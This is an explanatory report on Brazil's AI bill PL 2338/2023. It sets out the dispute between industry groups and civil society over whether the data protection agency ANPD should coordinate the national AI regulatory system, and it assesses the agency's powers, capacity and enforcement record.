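# The dispute between industry and civil society over the ANPD's central role in Brazil's AI regulation system (SIA)

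## What is the SIA, and what would the ANPD do in it?

PL 2338/2023 is Brazil's main bill on artificial intelligence. It places duties on companies and public bodies that develop, distribute or use AI systems, and gives rights to the people those systems affect. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, with four senators against, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's official log of the bill, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). In early December 2026 it was still before the Chamber.

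The duties depend on what a system is for. Article 13 bans some uses, including systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others, and systems that enable the production of child sexual abuse material. Campos Thomaz's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's chart of the Senate version, also lists autonomous weapons and tools that infer from someone's personality how likely they are to commit a crime. Article 14 names the purposes that make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, selecting students, and helping judges establish facts and apply the law. The main additional duty for high-risk systems is an algorithmic impact assessment, which sets out the system's effects on fundamental rights and the measures that would prevent or reduce the harmful ones. Article 12 allows but does not require a company to run a simpler self-assessment before launch to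 find out which category its system falls into.

Much of the dispute is about who would enforce these rules. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI), technology companies and trade associations want lighter duties and want each sector's existing regulators to lead. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reported resistance from the CNI, Google and Meta in the days before the Senate committee voted. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of more than 50 civil-society and academic organisations that work on digital rights, wants a central authority with strong powers, as do other civil-society groups and many academics. Not all academics agree. One set of slides from a hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados (the Chamber) proposes a coordinator that the regulators would elect from among themselves every two years.

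### The members of the system

The bill would be enforced through the National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy organisation that favours a stronger central authority, reproduces the Senate wording of the main articles beside its proposed amendments. Article 45 says the federal government "is authorised" to establish the SIA, with the ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator, as its coordinator. The bill calls the coordinator the "competent authority", a term that is not specific to data protection. The rapporteur's draft of 3 December 2024, which the Senado Federal published a week before the vote, defines the competent authority as a federal body with technical and decision-making autonomy that coordinates the SIA. The ANPD would hold that role because Article 45 names it.

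The SIA would also include sector regulators, which the same draft defines as federal executive bodies with a legal mandate over a specific sector. This would cover the Central Bank for banking, Anatel for telecommunications and Anvisa for health products, though the government would set the list later by executive act. The draft defines the SIA as having no hierarchy between these bodies and the coordinator. Under Article 45, one aim of the system is to "value and reinforce" the sector regulators' powers, in harmony with the ANPD's general powers.

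Two other bodies cannot impose fines themselves. The Permanent Council for AI Regulatory Cooperation (Cria) is the forum for cooperation. Its guidelines have some influence because the ANPD would base its criteria for impact assessments on them, according to a provision quoted in slides from another hearing at the Câmara dos Deputados. The Committee of AI Experts and Scientists (Cecia) would give technical and scientific guidance. Article 54 creates it in a single sentence and leaves the details to later regulation.

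Article 45 does not name Cade, the competition authority, as a member of the SIA. Under Article 49, the SIA's members must pass on to Cade anything relevant to competition law, and Cade may order developers to give access to the training data of high-risk systems when it has concrete signs of an infringement. Data Privacy Brasil wants Cade to be a member, partly because the bill does not specify how that access would work.

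### What the ANPD is now

The National Data Protection Agency (ANPD), originally the National Data Protection Authority, enforces the General Data Protection Law (LGPD), which Congress passed in 2018. At a Senate hearing, the agency dated its beginning to 6 November 2020, when the five directors of its first board were appointed (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023).

Under the LGPD, the ANPD writes regulations, inspects companies, and fines them up to 2% of their Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction. The law covers personal data in nearly every field, so the agency already deals with banks, hospitals and shops. The LGPD also gives it some authority over AI. Article 20 lets people ask for a review of decisions that affect their interests and that a company made solely by automated processing. If the company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the ANPD may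 audit the processing for discrimination.

This overlap is the main reason the agency was a candidate. In its 2023 analysis of the original bill, the ANPD listed the protection of rights, the classification of high-risk systems and the rules on governance among the points where the bill overlaps with the LGPD. FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, similarly describes the LGPD as a key instrument in the bill's regulatory structure. But many AI systems handle no personal data, such as one that looks for cracks in steel plates, and the ANPD has no mandate over them today. The bill would add that mandate and leave the agency's LGPD powers unchanged. Whether the agency could handle the extra work is disputed.

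### The ANPD's powers under the bill

As the SIA's coordinator, the ANPD would represent Brazil in international AI bodies under the direction of the executive, receive anonymous complaints, and sign regulatory agreements with the other members on how to divide their work (Article 46). Under Article 16, it would have to ensure that the law applies harmoniously and publish the consolidated national list of high-risk systems, using entries from the sector regulators.

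*General rules.* Article 46 provides twice for rules that apply across sectors. Item II covers binding rules on three subjects: what information companies must publish about their use of AI, how to carry out an impact assessment, and how to report serious incidents. The ANPD must write these "in collaboration" with the rest of the SIA. Item III is much wider, letting the ANPD issue "general rules on AI in the country" while the sector bodies write the specific ones. It doesn't list subjects or require collaboration, so the ANPD could read it narrowly, as adding little to item II, or broadly, as the basis for a whole code. Data Privacy Brasil seems not to want to depend on the broad reading, since its amendments make the three subjects of item II examples and add two more, on procedures to protect the rights of affected people and on minimum standards of transparency.

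Article 47 makes the ANPD the "residual regulator" for economic activities that have no regulator of their own, giving it full power to write rules, inspect and punish. The rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, reworded the article in the 3 December draft to make clear that the ANPD takes on this role only where no sector regulator exists. The role covers much of the economy, including most of retail and most ordinary software. The concept is legally unsettled. A separate legal opinion from Data Privacy Brasil (2025) examines whether Brazilian law has a concept of "residual regulator" at all, and how the role fits with a power to set guidelines that other regulators must follow.

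Under Article 49, the ANPD may carry out or order audits of high-risk systems, and of any system with significant legal effects, when it needs them to check compliance. That item does not limit the audits to fields without a regulator or require a sector regulator's consent. But the ANPD investigates suspected violations "jointly with the sector regulators". It may also demand details from any public body that develops or uses AI, and accredit outside institutions to see data for audits and research.

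Article 47 lets the ANPD impose sanctions as residual regulator, and Article 48 lets the sector regulators impose them, each within its own field. The articles on coordination contain no such power. On this reading, the ANPD could audit a telecommunications company's system, but only Anatel could fine the company under the AI law. *What is Brazil AI Bill 2338/2023?*, a guide by the software vendor FairNow, puts the maximum fine at R$50 million or 2% of annual revenue, the same figures as in the LGPD.

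### What sector regulators keep, and what happens in a conflict

Sector regulators keep many powers. Under Article 48, they regulate, inspect and punish within the fields that other laws already assign them, and they write the specific AI rules for those fields. Under Article 16, they decide which uses count as high-risk within the purposes of Article 14, receive and analyse the impact assessments, and hear petitions from companies that think their system should not be classified as high-risk. New high-risk classifications require public participation, an analysis of regulatory impact and a transition period. A sector regulator may settle a case with a company on its own, whereas the ANPD, under Article 49, settles jointly with the sector regulators.

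The ANPD shares several other powers with the sector regulators. It may move a system into a different risk category or order an impact assessment, but only in collaboration with them and after the company has had a chance to respond. Together they write the procedures for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under supervision and relaxed rules. A sector regulator that runs a sandbox must notify the ANPD, which may comment. The ANPD also decides with the sector regulators when developers of general-purpose AI can have lighter duties.

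If the ANPD and a sector regulator disagree, each can point to an article that favours it. Article 48 requires sector rules to respect the ANPD's general rules, while Article 16 gives sector regulators the "prevailing" say on technical and specific aspects of AI in their markets. Many questions fall into both areas. For example, how a lender should test its model for racial bias is a technical question about credit models, but it is also a question about fundamental rights, on which Article 16 lets the ANPD issue general guidance. The bill offers regulatory agreements and the forum of Cria as ways to settle such disagreements, but both depend on the parties agreeing, and Articles 45 to 49 don't say who decides if they can't.

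The LGPD is firmer than the AI bill about which regulator prevails. Its Article 55-K gives the ANPD's powers precedence over those of other public bodies wherever the protection of personal data is at stake. Data Privacy Brasil, which sees a conflict of powers in the bill's current design, wants the bill to give the ANPD the final administrative say on what the law means, priority in opening inspections, and the right to revise the sector regulators' high-risk classifications. The slides from the Chamber that quote Cria's role would fill the same gap in the opposite way, with a new paragraph in Article 1 under which the sector regulator would prevail in its own sector.

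### Two cases

For a bank that uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the ANPD would write the general rules, such as how the bank must report a serious incident. The Central Bank would write the specific rules, decide whether this kind of system is high-risk, and receive the impact assessment if it is.

The Central Bank is also the natural inspector. It already supervises banks' risk models in line with the principles of the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute, explains in its report on the bill that these principles require supervisors to check that banks regularly validate their models and understand their limits. The ANPD could still order its own audit if the system is high-risk or has significant legal effects, which a refused loan might well have. The two regulators would investigate suspected violations jointly.

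The Central Bank would impose any fine on the bank under the AI law. The ANPD could fine the bank separately under the LGPD if the system misused personal data, so a single faulty model could lead to proceedings under both laws. Senators proposed amendments against cumulative sanctions, but Gomes's November 2024 report, *Complementação de Voto*, lists them as rejected.

The second case is a program that ranks job applicants for a chain of clothes shops. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose under Article 14, and neither clothes shops nor recruitment software has a regulator comparable to the Central Bank, so Article 47 applies. The ANPD writes both the general and the specific rules, receives the impact assessment, audits the program, investigates complaints and imposes any fine. An applicant who suspects discrimination can turn only to the ANPD under the AI law.

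The government decides which bodies join the SIA, so if it added the Ministry of Labour as the regulator of hiring, the ministry could claim this case. The wording of Article 47 could also cause a dispute, because the test is whether the *economic activity* has a regulator, not the use of the system. If the bank from the first case bought the same ranking program to hire its own tellers, the Central Bank could argue that it oversees the program because banking is a regulated activity, and the ANPD could answer that hiring tellers is not banking.

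## Why do industry groups want sector regulators to lead?

The CNI wants most such disputes resolved in the sector regulator's favour. In August 2025 it gave the Chamber a list of the changes it wants, which Pastl Pontes (2025) sets out on its behalf in *Considerações Competitividade e Ecossistema*. Under its proposal, the central authority would only coordinate. The sector bodies with the most specialised knowledge would handle technical regulation and inspection, and sector rules would prevail over general ones.

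This would considerably reduce the ANPD's role. The ANPD would lose its power to order audits, and a sector regulator's rules would override any general rules it still issued. Pastl Pontes does not mention the ANPD's role as residual regulator.

The CNI also wants the law to regulate only high-risk uses and the "excessive-risk" uses that the bill bans. It asks for fewer algorithmic impact assessments, and for flexibility on off-the-shelf software and on AI built into products that other rules already cover. Only one of the eight objections Pastl Pontes lists is about how the bill divides powers between the central authority and the sector bodies. The others include the bill's coverage of AI design and development, its loose definition of high risk, and its limits on training models with copyrighted works. Congress could grant nearly all of these requests without changing the central role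 the Senate gave the ANPD.

Industry groups often make the two kinds of demand together. At a hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Christina Aires, a lawyer for the CNI, spoke about both. She told senators that manufacturers already use AI systems in which machines interact only with other machines, with no personal data and no risk to people, and that they fear new governance duties for these systems. This complaint is about scope, so an exemption would address it whichever regulator was in charge. The problem may also be smaller than Aires suggested, since most simple systems fall into the low-risk category and carry few duties, according to FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025).

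### The two cases under the CNI's model

The change of regulator would be modest for the bank that uses AI to decide on loans. The Central Bank would keep all its powers, and the ANPD could no longer order its own audit of the bank. If the ANPD's general rule on reporting incidents clashed with a Central Bank rule, the Central Bank's rule would apply. The ANPD would still enforce the LGPD.

The narrower scope would matter more to the borrower. Under the Senate text, everyone affected by an AI system has rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, whatever the system's risk category. FIEMG points out that the rights to a detailed explanation, to contest a decision and to human review apply only to high-risk systems. If the law covered only high-risk and banned uses, and the Central Bank found that the loan system was not high-risk, the law would not apply to it at all. The borrower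 would then have to rely on the LGPD and consumer law.

The chain of clothes shops that ranks job applicants is a harder case for the CNI. Recruitment is a high-risk purpose, so even the narrower scope covers it. But clothes shops have no sector regulator, and an authority that only coordinates cannot inspect or fine them. At the September 2024 hearing, Aires responded to this problem with a "principle of speciality", under which the agency with the most expertise in a subject would also take on unregulated fields. She did not say which agency would oversee hiring. The Ministry of Labour has expertise in employment and the ANPD in automated decisions, so both could claim the case or both could decline it. If neither took it, a rejected applicant would have to go to court, and the CNI already objects to the bill partly on the grounds that it would increase litigation.

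### Overlapping powers and double sanctions

The bill gives good grounds for the complaint about overlap, because it lets the ANPD and a sector regulator each claim final authority over the same question. The complaint also has support outside industry, from the competition authority, Cade (2024), which commented on an April 2024 draft that still made it a member of the SIA. Cade welcomed a central coordinator working with the sector regulators, but asked for detailed rules on how they would share information and investigate together. It warned that regulators acting in isolation could give companies contradictory orders.

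Cade based part of its request on a 2019 law that requires regulatory agencies to report suspected competition offences to it. Cade proposed a similar duty for the SIA's members, and access for itself to the training data of high-risk systems. Article 49 of the Senate text contains close equivalents of both. Cade also drafted a procedure for joint investigations, in which one regulator would make the request and the others would have to agree.

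All this supports the CNI's concern about contradictory orders better than its proposal to weaken the coordinator. Such orders arise when several regulators act on the same system, and a weaker coordinator would leave just as many regulators. A company that sells across sectors might be worse off. *Informação Técnica* (Carneiro and Fernandes, 2025), a summary of the hearing by two of the Chamber's consultants, reports an example from Jonathan Goudinho of IBM Brasil, who described a language model that customers can use both in retail and for medical diagnosis. Goudinho argued that the company applying the model has more control over the final risk than its developer does. But under the CNI's model, Anvisa could write one set of rules for the diagnostic use and another body could write a different set for retail, with no general rule above them. Pastl Pontes himself stresses that AI technologies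 are used across sectors, citing driver assistance in cars and guided vehicles in factories.

Unlike industry groups, the ANPD sees regulatory overlap as a reason for a central authority. Senado Federal's *9ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) records ANPD director Miriam Wimmer telling senators that such an authority reduces overlap by giving companies one consistent source of guidance. She said sector regulators could still write their own rules, as they do alongside the LGPD. Wimmer's agency stood to gain the central role. At the same hearing, Rodrigo da Silva Ferreira, the data protection officer of Brazil's mint, doubted that even a central body limited to coordination could avoid overlap, since different stages of one product can fall under different regulators. His doubt applies equally to the coordinator the CNI wants.

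Double sanctions are a narrower problem. Under the Senate text, a company could receive two fines under the AI law for the same conduct only if two regulators claimed authority over the same field, as they might over the bank's hiring of tellers. A company is more likely to be fined once under the AI law and once under the LGPD, which the CNI's model would not prevent. Congress could prevent this by adding a clause against cumulative fines to either model.

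### What sector regulators know

Industry groups' best-supported argument is that sector regulators have relevant expertise, since some already have rules that apply to AI. Thirty-six organisations, most of them trade associations, cite several of these rules in an undated open letter to Congress, *Diretrizes e alternativas para o debate sobre o Marco Regulatório*. Banks must follow risk management rules that extend to their credit models. Since 2022 Anvisa has had requirements for software that works as a medical device, including requirements on accuracy, reliability and data governance.

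Such rules take specialist knowledge to write. Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) includes an example from Fernando Malerbi of the Brazilian Diabetes Society. He told senators that regulation has to distinguish between an algorithm misjudging the nutrients in a photographed meal and one missing a retinal disease that leads to blindness. He expected the health sector to have its own regulation and had already discussed the subject with Anvisa's staff.

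At the hearing where Wimmer spoke, Abraão Balbino e Silva, a senior official at Anatel, said that his agency had spent 25 years learning to regulate and that nobody could create a body within a year that could do everything the bill required. He too spoke for an agency with a stake in the outcome.

This evidence is strong for banks and hospitals but has little bearing on clothes shops. It is also weaker on discrimination than on accuracy. When the letter's signatories argue that Brazilian law already forbids discriminatory AI, they rely mainly on the Constitution and on general laws such as the LGPD, which the ANPD enforces.

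### Compliance costs and lost investment

Industry groups base their claims about cost on real duties but give no figures. At the September 2024 hearing, the lawyer Luis Fernando Prado objected that the draft then before the Senate required every developer and user of an AI system to write a preliminary risk assessment and keep it for five years. He argued that nearly all software will soon contain AI, so companies would need a whole department for the paperwork. The Senate later made the assessment voluntary, which removes much of his objection, but the duty could return. Carneiro and Fernandes report that Renan Gaya of the Ministry of Management asked the Chamber in September 2025 to make a simplified version compulsory.

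Industry groups are mainly concerned about small firms. Loren Spíndola of ABES, the software companies' association, told senators in October 2023 that start-ups should not have to appoint a separate officer for AI ethics when existing staff could do the work. Cade, the antitrust agency, made the more general argument that heavy compliance costs can keep small companies out of a market and so entrench large ones. This is economic reasoning rather than measurement, but Cade has no products to sell. The bill does provide for lighter treatment of start-ups, although Goudinho called those provisions generic and too dependent on future regulation.

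The cost argument gives little reason to choose one regulator over another. A start-up pays for an impact assessment whether the ANPD or Anvisa receives it. Putting a sector regulator in charge would save the start-up money if that regulator demanded less, or if the start-up already reported to it for other reasons. A small supplier to hospitals, banks and shops might pay more, because it would have to follow several sets of rules.

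The claim about investment is only an assertion so far. Pastl Pontes says the bill would cause capital flight, the emigration of skilled people and technological delay, but he gives no estimate of any of them and names no project that a company has cancelled or moved. Spíndola said that if the bill had already been law, "we wouldn't have ChatGPT". Wimmer replied that regulatory sandboxes exist to let companies try out new products of this kind. The letter's signatories want a regulatory impact analysis before Congress votes on any general AI law. That analysis could test the claims about cost and investment, but the signatories offer no estimate of their own.

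### Kaufman's rotating coordinator

Dora Kaufman, an academic who studies the social effects of AI, also wants sector regulators to lead, but for her own reasons. According to Carneiro and Fernandes, she told the Chamber in September 2025 that neither the ANPD nor any other central agency could know enough to regulate so many sectors. Under her proposal, sector agencies would have the final decision in their own fields, and ministries would regulate fields that have no agency. The SIA's members would elect one of their number every two years as coordinator, to harmonise the rules and spread good practice.

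Unlike the CNI, Kaufman accounts for the clothes shops, because she would have the Ministry of Labour regulate hiring. But under her plan, seven ministries would each set up a new department, and both the ministries and the agencies would need training first. Aires had objected that a single authority would lack the staff and money for the job, though seven new departments would need both too. Ministries also answer to a minister, whereas the bill requires its competent authority to have technical and decision-making autonomy. And if regulators learn as slowly as Balbino says, a coordinator with a two-year term would have little time left in the role after learning it.

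Kaufman also objects that the ANPD's expertise is in personal data, which she argues most AI applications don't involve. Lucas Borges de Carvalho, a project manager at the ANPD, had addressed this point two years earlier, at the hearing where Malerbi spoke. He told senators that many of the uses the bill lists as high-risk do involve personal data, such as those in employment, migration control and health. He added that the boundary between personal and non-personal data is fluid, because combining non-personal data from several sources can sometimes reveal facts about a person. Carvalho had an institutional interest in this answer, and he was discussing the original bill, not the Senate's final text.

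Both claims can be true, because Kaufman is describing AI applications in general and Carvalho is describing those that would carry the heaviest duties. Neither gave a count. Among the Senate's high-risk purposes, recruitment depends on personal data, while controlling electricity and water supplies mostly does not. Kaufman's objection is therefore strongest for infrastructure, where specialised agencies already exist and would also regulate under the Senate text. It is weak for recruitment, which the ANPD would regulate itself. The CNI's demand on scope would weaken the objection further. If the law excluded low-risk uses, it would not cover most of the factory systems Aires described, and a larger share of the remaining uses would involve personal data.

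### How far industry agrees

Business groups broadly agree that sector regulators should have a large role, but disagree on what the central body should do. The CNI accepts a central authority that coordinates. The open letter's signatories, who include ABES and associations of fintechs, credit bureaus and private health plans, reject a central AI regulator with powers to write rules and impose sanctions. They don't object to the ANPD in general, and name it first among the regulators whose expertise the law should value. They also want someone to harmonise rules and settle jurisdictional conflicts, and suggest that an existing institution could do it. At the October 2023 hearing, Hélio Ferreira Moraes of the Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce took a position closer to the Senate's design. He warned against a single standard for every sector, but wanted the authority to have general power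 to regulate and inspect on cross-cutting matters.

Other companies have focused on how much the law would regulate. Carneiro and Fernandes report that Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, the telecommunications association, asked the Chamber to exclude his sector from the law. This would leave Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, with little AI regulation to lead. Goudinho of IBM asked for clearer criteria for high risk and a "safe harbour" for companies that follow international technical standards, but none of his recommendations concerned the coordinator.

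Google and Meta did not sign the open letter in their own names. The Information Technology Industry Council, a Washington association of technology companies, gave evidence at the September 2024 hearing. Its vice-president Courtney Lang raised three main concerns: individual rights that she thought too broad, an unclear definition of high risk, and duties that would cover too many general-purpose systems. She did not ask the senators to choose a different authority or limit its powers.

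## Why do civil-society groups want a central authority, and is the ANPD able to be one?

CDR and the consumer-protection institute Idec want the law to name its central authority, give people enforceable rights, require impact assessments and provide for sanctions. Data Privacy Brasil wants the same. Its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) sets out these demands as draft articles for the Chamber's special committee on AI.

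The rejected applicant at the chain of clothes shops has the clearest need for a central authority. Her right to an explanation does little for her if no authority can order the company to give one, and under the Senate text that authority would be the ANPD. People in regulated fields have a similar but weaker need. Under Article 7, the ANPD would set the deadlines and procedures for explanations in every sector. Without a common rule, a bank customer and a hospital patient could wait very different lengths of time for an explanation.

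Data Privacy Brasil shares industry's fear of contradictory rules but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that the Senate text invites a build-up of such rules, which only a stronger coordinator can prevent. Under its amendments, sector regulators would have to base specific AI rules on parameters the ANPD had already set. They would also lose their power to write the procedure for impact assessments, but would gain some duties, such as auditing regularly for bias and deciding when an outside professional must carry out an impact assessment.

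The amended Article 16 would let the ANPD revise a sector regulator's list of high-risk systems, but it keeps the wording that gives sector regulators the "prevailing" say on technical matters. A regulator that disagreed with a revision could still rely on that wording to oppose it.

### What Data Privacy Brasil dislikes in the Senate text

Data Privacy Brasil supports the ANPD as coordinator but not the whole bill. It wants a new right for people to refuse the use of their personal data to train AI. It points out that X, LinkedIn and Meta started using their users' data for training by default, and although it wants to give the ANPD more power, it considers the agency's response insufficient.

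It also objects that the exemption for national defence has no conditions, and asks for the LGPD's due-process wording. It finds the bill weak on AI-generated disinformation and wants a definition of "vulnerable group", which the bill uses but never defines. Like most of the CNI's objections, these don't concern who coordinates the SIA.

### Palma's legal opinion

Data Privacy Brasil also commissioned the law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma to write a legal opinion on how the bill divides powers. In *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, Palma (2025) defends the Senate's basic design. Palma agrees with Kaufman that no central agency could know enough to regulate every sector, and adds that companies might capture such a "super agency". Palma therefore wants a generalist coordinator that writes the common rules and leaves the specific ones to specialists.

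The coordinator would also have to cover fields that have no regulator. Otherwise, she argues, politicians would have a reason to abolish a regulator or strip it of its powers to free AI in that field from control. She would keep this function but drop the name "residual regulator", which Brazilian public law doesn't otherwise use.

Palma sorts the bill's rule-making powers by who may use them. *Reserved* powers belong either to the ANPD alone or to the sector regulators alone. The sector regulators' reserved powers include receiving impact assessments and reports of serious incidents. The ANPD's include setting the general rules and the deadlines for explanations. Article 50 also reserves to the ANPD the power to take preventive measures, including a coercive fine, when a company's AI may cause harm that is hard to repair. The article does not limit this power to fields without a regulator,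 so the ANPD might be able to put financial pressure on a telecommunications company, even though Anatel would impose the ordinary fine.

The reserved powers overlap with those of the sector regulators on impact assessments. One paragraph of Article 25 gives the ANPD the task of setting how often companies must update their assessments, and the next paragraph gives the same task to the sector regulators. Article 26 also gives the ANPD the task of setting general parameters for the assessments in collaboration with the rest of the SIA. A maker of medical software could not tell from these provisions whether to follow the ANPD or Anvisa. Palma lists all three provisions but proposes only a small change of wording to Article 26. Data Privacy Brasil's plan to take impact-assessment procedure away from the sector regulators would remove the overlap.

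The ANPD and the sector regulators can each use *common* powers independently. Palma thinks this suits simple duties, such as passing information to Cade, but is risky for rulemaking. If both can write rules for regulatory sandboxes, companies will apply to whichever is more lenient. She would limit the ANPD's sandboxes mainly to high-risk systems, systems used across sectors, and fields without a regulator.

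*Shared* powers are those the ANPD uses "in collaboration" with the other bodies. The bill leaves open whether the ANPD may go ahead when a sector regulator objects. Palma reads the bill as letting the other bodies comment but leaving the decision to the ANPD, and she wants the law to confirm this by defining collaboration as non-binding. But she thinks joint investigations require the agreement of all the bodies involved. On that view, the Central Bank could block a joint investigation of a bank's loan system by refusing to take part, although the ANPD could still order an audit.

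Palma disagrees with her client, Data Privacy Brasil, about how far the ANPD's power to issue general rules should extend. She fears that the ANPD could read this power so broadly that it took over the sector regulators' work. She would restrict it to cases the law provides for, the exercise of rights, safeguards against serious risks, and the coordination of the SIA, while Data Privacy Brasil would widen it. She also wants the ANPD's guidelines to be recommendations, while Data Privacy Brasil wants them to bind sector regulators. These differences make the opinion more credible as independent analysis, but they also mean that Data Privacy Brasil can cite it in support of only some of its amendments.

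### Would her tools prevent overlap?

Palma proposes that the ANPD host a joint online agenda of all the AI rules that SIA members are preparing. Members could comment on each rule when work on it began and again after public consultation. Two regulators working on the same subject could merge their work into one rule, as ministries did in 2023 for the sharing of utility poles. The agenda would also push regulators to follow a proper procedure. Palma cites research from the law school FGV Direito Rio, which found that federal agencies had issued 50.1% of their rules without first analyzing their regulatory impact.

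Her next tool, the coordinated decision, already exists in Brazilian law. Since 2021, three or more public bodies have been able to decide a matter together, but she knows of no case in which they have done so. Some scholars blame this on the minimum of three bodies and the ban on using the procedure for sanctions. Her simpler version needs only two regulators. They would have to include whatever they agreed on in their rules, but the procedure would not settle their disagreements.

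She suggests handling those disagreements through appeals. A sector regulator could appeal against an ANPD rule that was not general or that harmed its sector, and the ANPD could do the same against a sector rule that contradicted the general ones. The appeal would suspend the rule. If the regulator that wrote it rejected the appeal, the dispute could go to a chamber of the AGU, the federal attorney-general's office.

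Suppose the ANPD issued a general rule on testing for racial bias and the Central Bank thought it interfered with credit models. The Central Bank could have the rule suspended, leaving borrowers without its protection until the dispute was settled. But there would at least be a forum for settling it, which Articles 45 to 49 of the Senate text do not provide.

The opinion therefore only partly resolves the objection about overlapping powers. Palma concedes that no design can prevent every conflict. The joint agenda would probably identify many conflicts early and with little effort. Deadlock is harder to resolve, and the draft articles at the end of her opinion cover the agenda and coordinated decisions but not the appeal. Congress could adopt all of them and still have no procedure to follow if neither regulator gives way.

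### Who else supports the ANPD

The ANPD proposed itself as the central authority in May 2024. Its officials had given senators its main reasons in 2023, saying that companies would have one source of guidance and that many high-risk uses of AI involve personal data. Because the agency would gain power from the role, its record is better evidence of its ability than its own arguments are.

CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, has less to gain. Its members come from government, business, civil society and academia. It supports the ANPD as coordinator of a decentralised system in which sector regulators keep authority over their own fields, but it asked for changes to the bill.

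### Staff and money

The ANPD has grown quickly from a very small start. It began as part of the Presidency, with 36 posts and no permanent staff, according to the ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It had 50 people in 2021 and 412 by October 2026, according to the agency's review of its first six years, cited in *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026), an article for the news site Capital Digital. In September, the same site had reported a figure of about 500, from a panel of ANPD officials.

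Most of these staff may not stay. Of the 412, 87% were either on loan from other public bodies (188) or on temporary contracts of up to five years (171). When the ANPD became an agency, it gained 200 permanent posts for data protection specialists, but it has yet to fill them. Palma worries that the ANPD may lack the capacity for the residual role, which could leave a field without effective regulation even though the ANPD is formally responsible for it.

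The ANPD is building up its knowledge of AI. *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* (Lobato, 2026) reports that the agency is setting up an AI centre to train specialists and provide the infrastructure for analysing AI systems. The technology department responsible for the centre grew from 17 people in April 2026 to 43 by September. The ANPD has also been running its first AI sandbox, in which three companies in medical diagnosis, transport and financial-sector security are testing how to explain automated decisions under Article 20 of the LGPD. This testing is close to the work the bill would require, but the ANPD would oversee far more than three companies as residual regulator.

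The ANPD still relies on outside consultants for some expertise. It has commissioned five studies through the UN Development Programme, including one on AI agents, at R$82,847 each (Queiroz, 2026, *ANPD paga R$ 82,8 mil por consultoria*). The agency may also have difficulty recruiting senior specialists. In December 2026 it opened the post of head of security-incident investigations to private-sector candidates at R$14,420 a month, about half of what a comparable private-sector manager earns, according to *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados* (Queiroz, 2026).

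The ANPD's budget has grown, but the agency struggled to spend as planned in 2025. It completed 35% of its planned purchases, or 48% by value, against a target of at least 80%. The ANPD says some of the remaining purchases were close to completion at the end of the year.

The ANPD will also have to use any new money and staff to enforce the ECA Digital, which protects children online. It has enforced that law since September 2025 and plans to devote its second sandbox to it.

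### Independence

The ANPD is formally more independent than when the Senate began work on the bill. It was part of the Presidency until 2022. A provisional measure of September 2025, which became law in February 2026, made it a regulatory agency under the same general statute as Anatel and Anvisa. New directors serve five years instead of four. The agency remains attached to the Ministry of Justice but makes its own technical decisions.

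The president of Brazil still chooses the ANPD's directors, with the legislature's approval. Jair Bolsonaro chose the agency's first head, Waldemar Ortunho, a retired army colonel, for a special six-year term. Queiroz calls the appointment controversial, partly because of the number of military men on the first board. Ortunho's term ended in November 2026, and Iagê Miola was acting president at the start of December. Sector regulators have similar political appointments, so the ANPD's appointments are a weak reason to prefer those regulators.

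### The sanctions record

The most damaging figure for the ANPD's case is the 78% of its sanction proceedings that were unfinished in October 2026. Queiroz reports that the agency had opened 36 since November 2020 and completed eight. The ANPD's annual report gives a total of nine completed: three in 2023, six in 2024 and none in 2025. Neither source explains the difference, but the annual report's figures are for first decisions by the enforcement department, so one of the nine may not have been final.

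The percentage is roughly right but misleading, because most of the open cases were new. Twenty-one of the 36 proceedings are against organisations that ignored the ANPD's requests to appoint a data protection officer or provide a contact channel. The agency was still considering whether to open these in late June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026), so they were about four months old at most when it took its count. If none had finished by then, seven of the other 15 (47%) were open.

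These 21 cases came from a check on 56 organisations. Another 27 corrected everything without a sanction, and eight received warnings. A count of sanctions leaves out such corrections, which matters because the agency's policy is to seek corrections before it punishes.

The cases that did finish are better evidence of slowness. The average time from formal charge to first decision rose from 474 days in 2023 to 609 in 2024, against the agency's own baseline of 288. At the 2024 pace, the rejected job applicant would wait 20 months for a decision after the ANPD charged the company, plus however long the investigation took. The job would have been filled long before then, although a decision could still protect later applicants.

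The ANPD has become much tougher in 2026. In 2025 the law firm TozziniFreire counted only one fine in the agency's history, of R$14,400. The other sanctions were against public bodies, such as warnings to the Ministry of Health. In August 2026 the agency fined TikTok's owner, ByteDance, R$153.7 million for how it handled children's data, and the company committed to a compliance plan (ANPD, 2026). Queiroz notes that the six-year review doesn't make clear whether ByteDance has paid. In *O novo normal da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, the lawyer Felipe Palhares (2026) calls the agency's new approach "demanding" and counts 24 sanction proceedings begun by the end of July. The TikTok case shows that the ANPD can now punish a large technology company, but not yet that it can handle many such cases at once.

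### The backlog in writing rules

Slow rule-making may be a bigger problem for a coordinator than slow sanctions, since sector regulators would impose many of the fines but everyone would depend on the ANPD's general rules. The agency planned 19 regulatory projects for 2025 and 2026. Queiroz reports that by October 2026 it had completed or closed two, was still working on 16 and had not started one. The unfinished projects include rules on AI, biometric data and people's rights under the LGPD. The agency aimed to publish two items in 2025 and published neither, although it held consultations on several projects.

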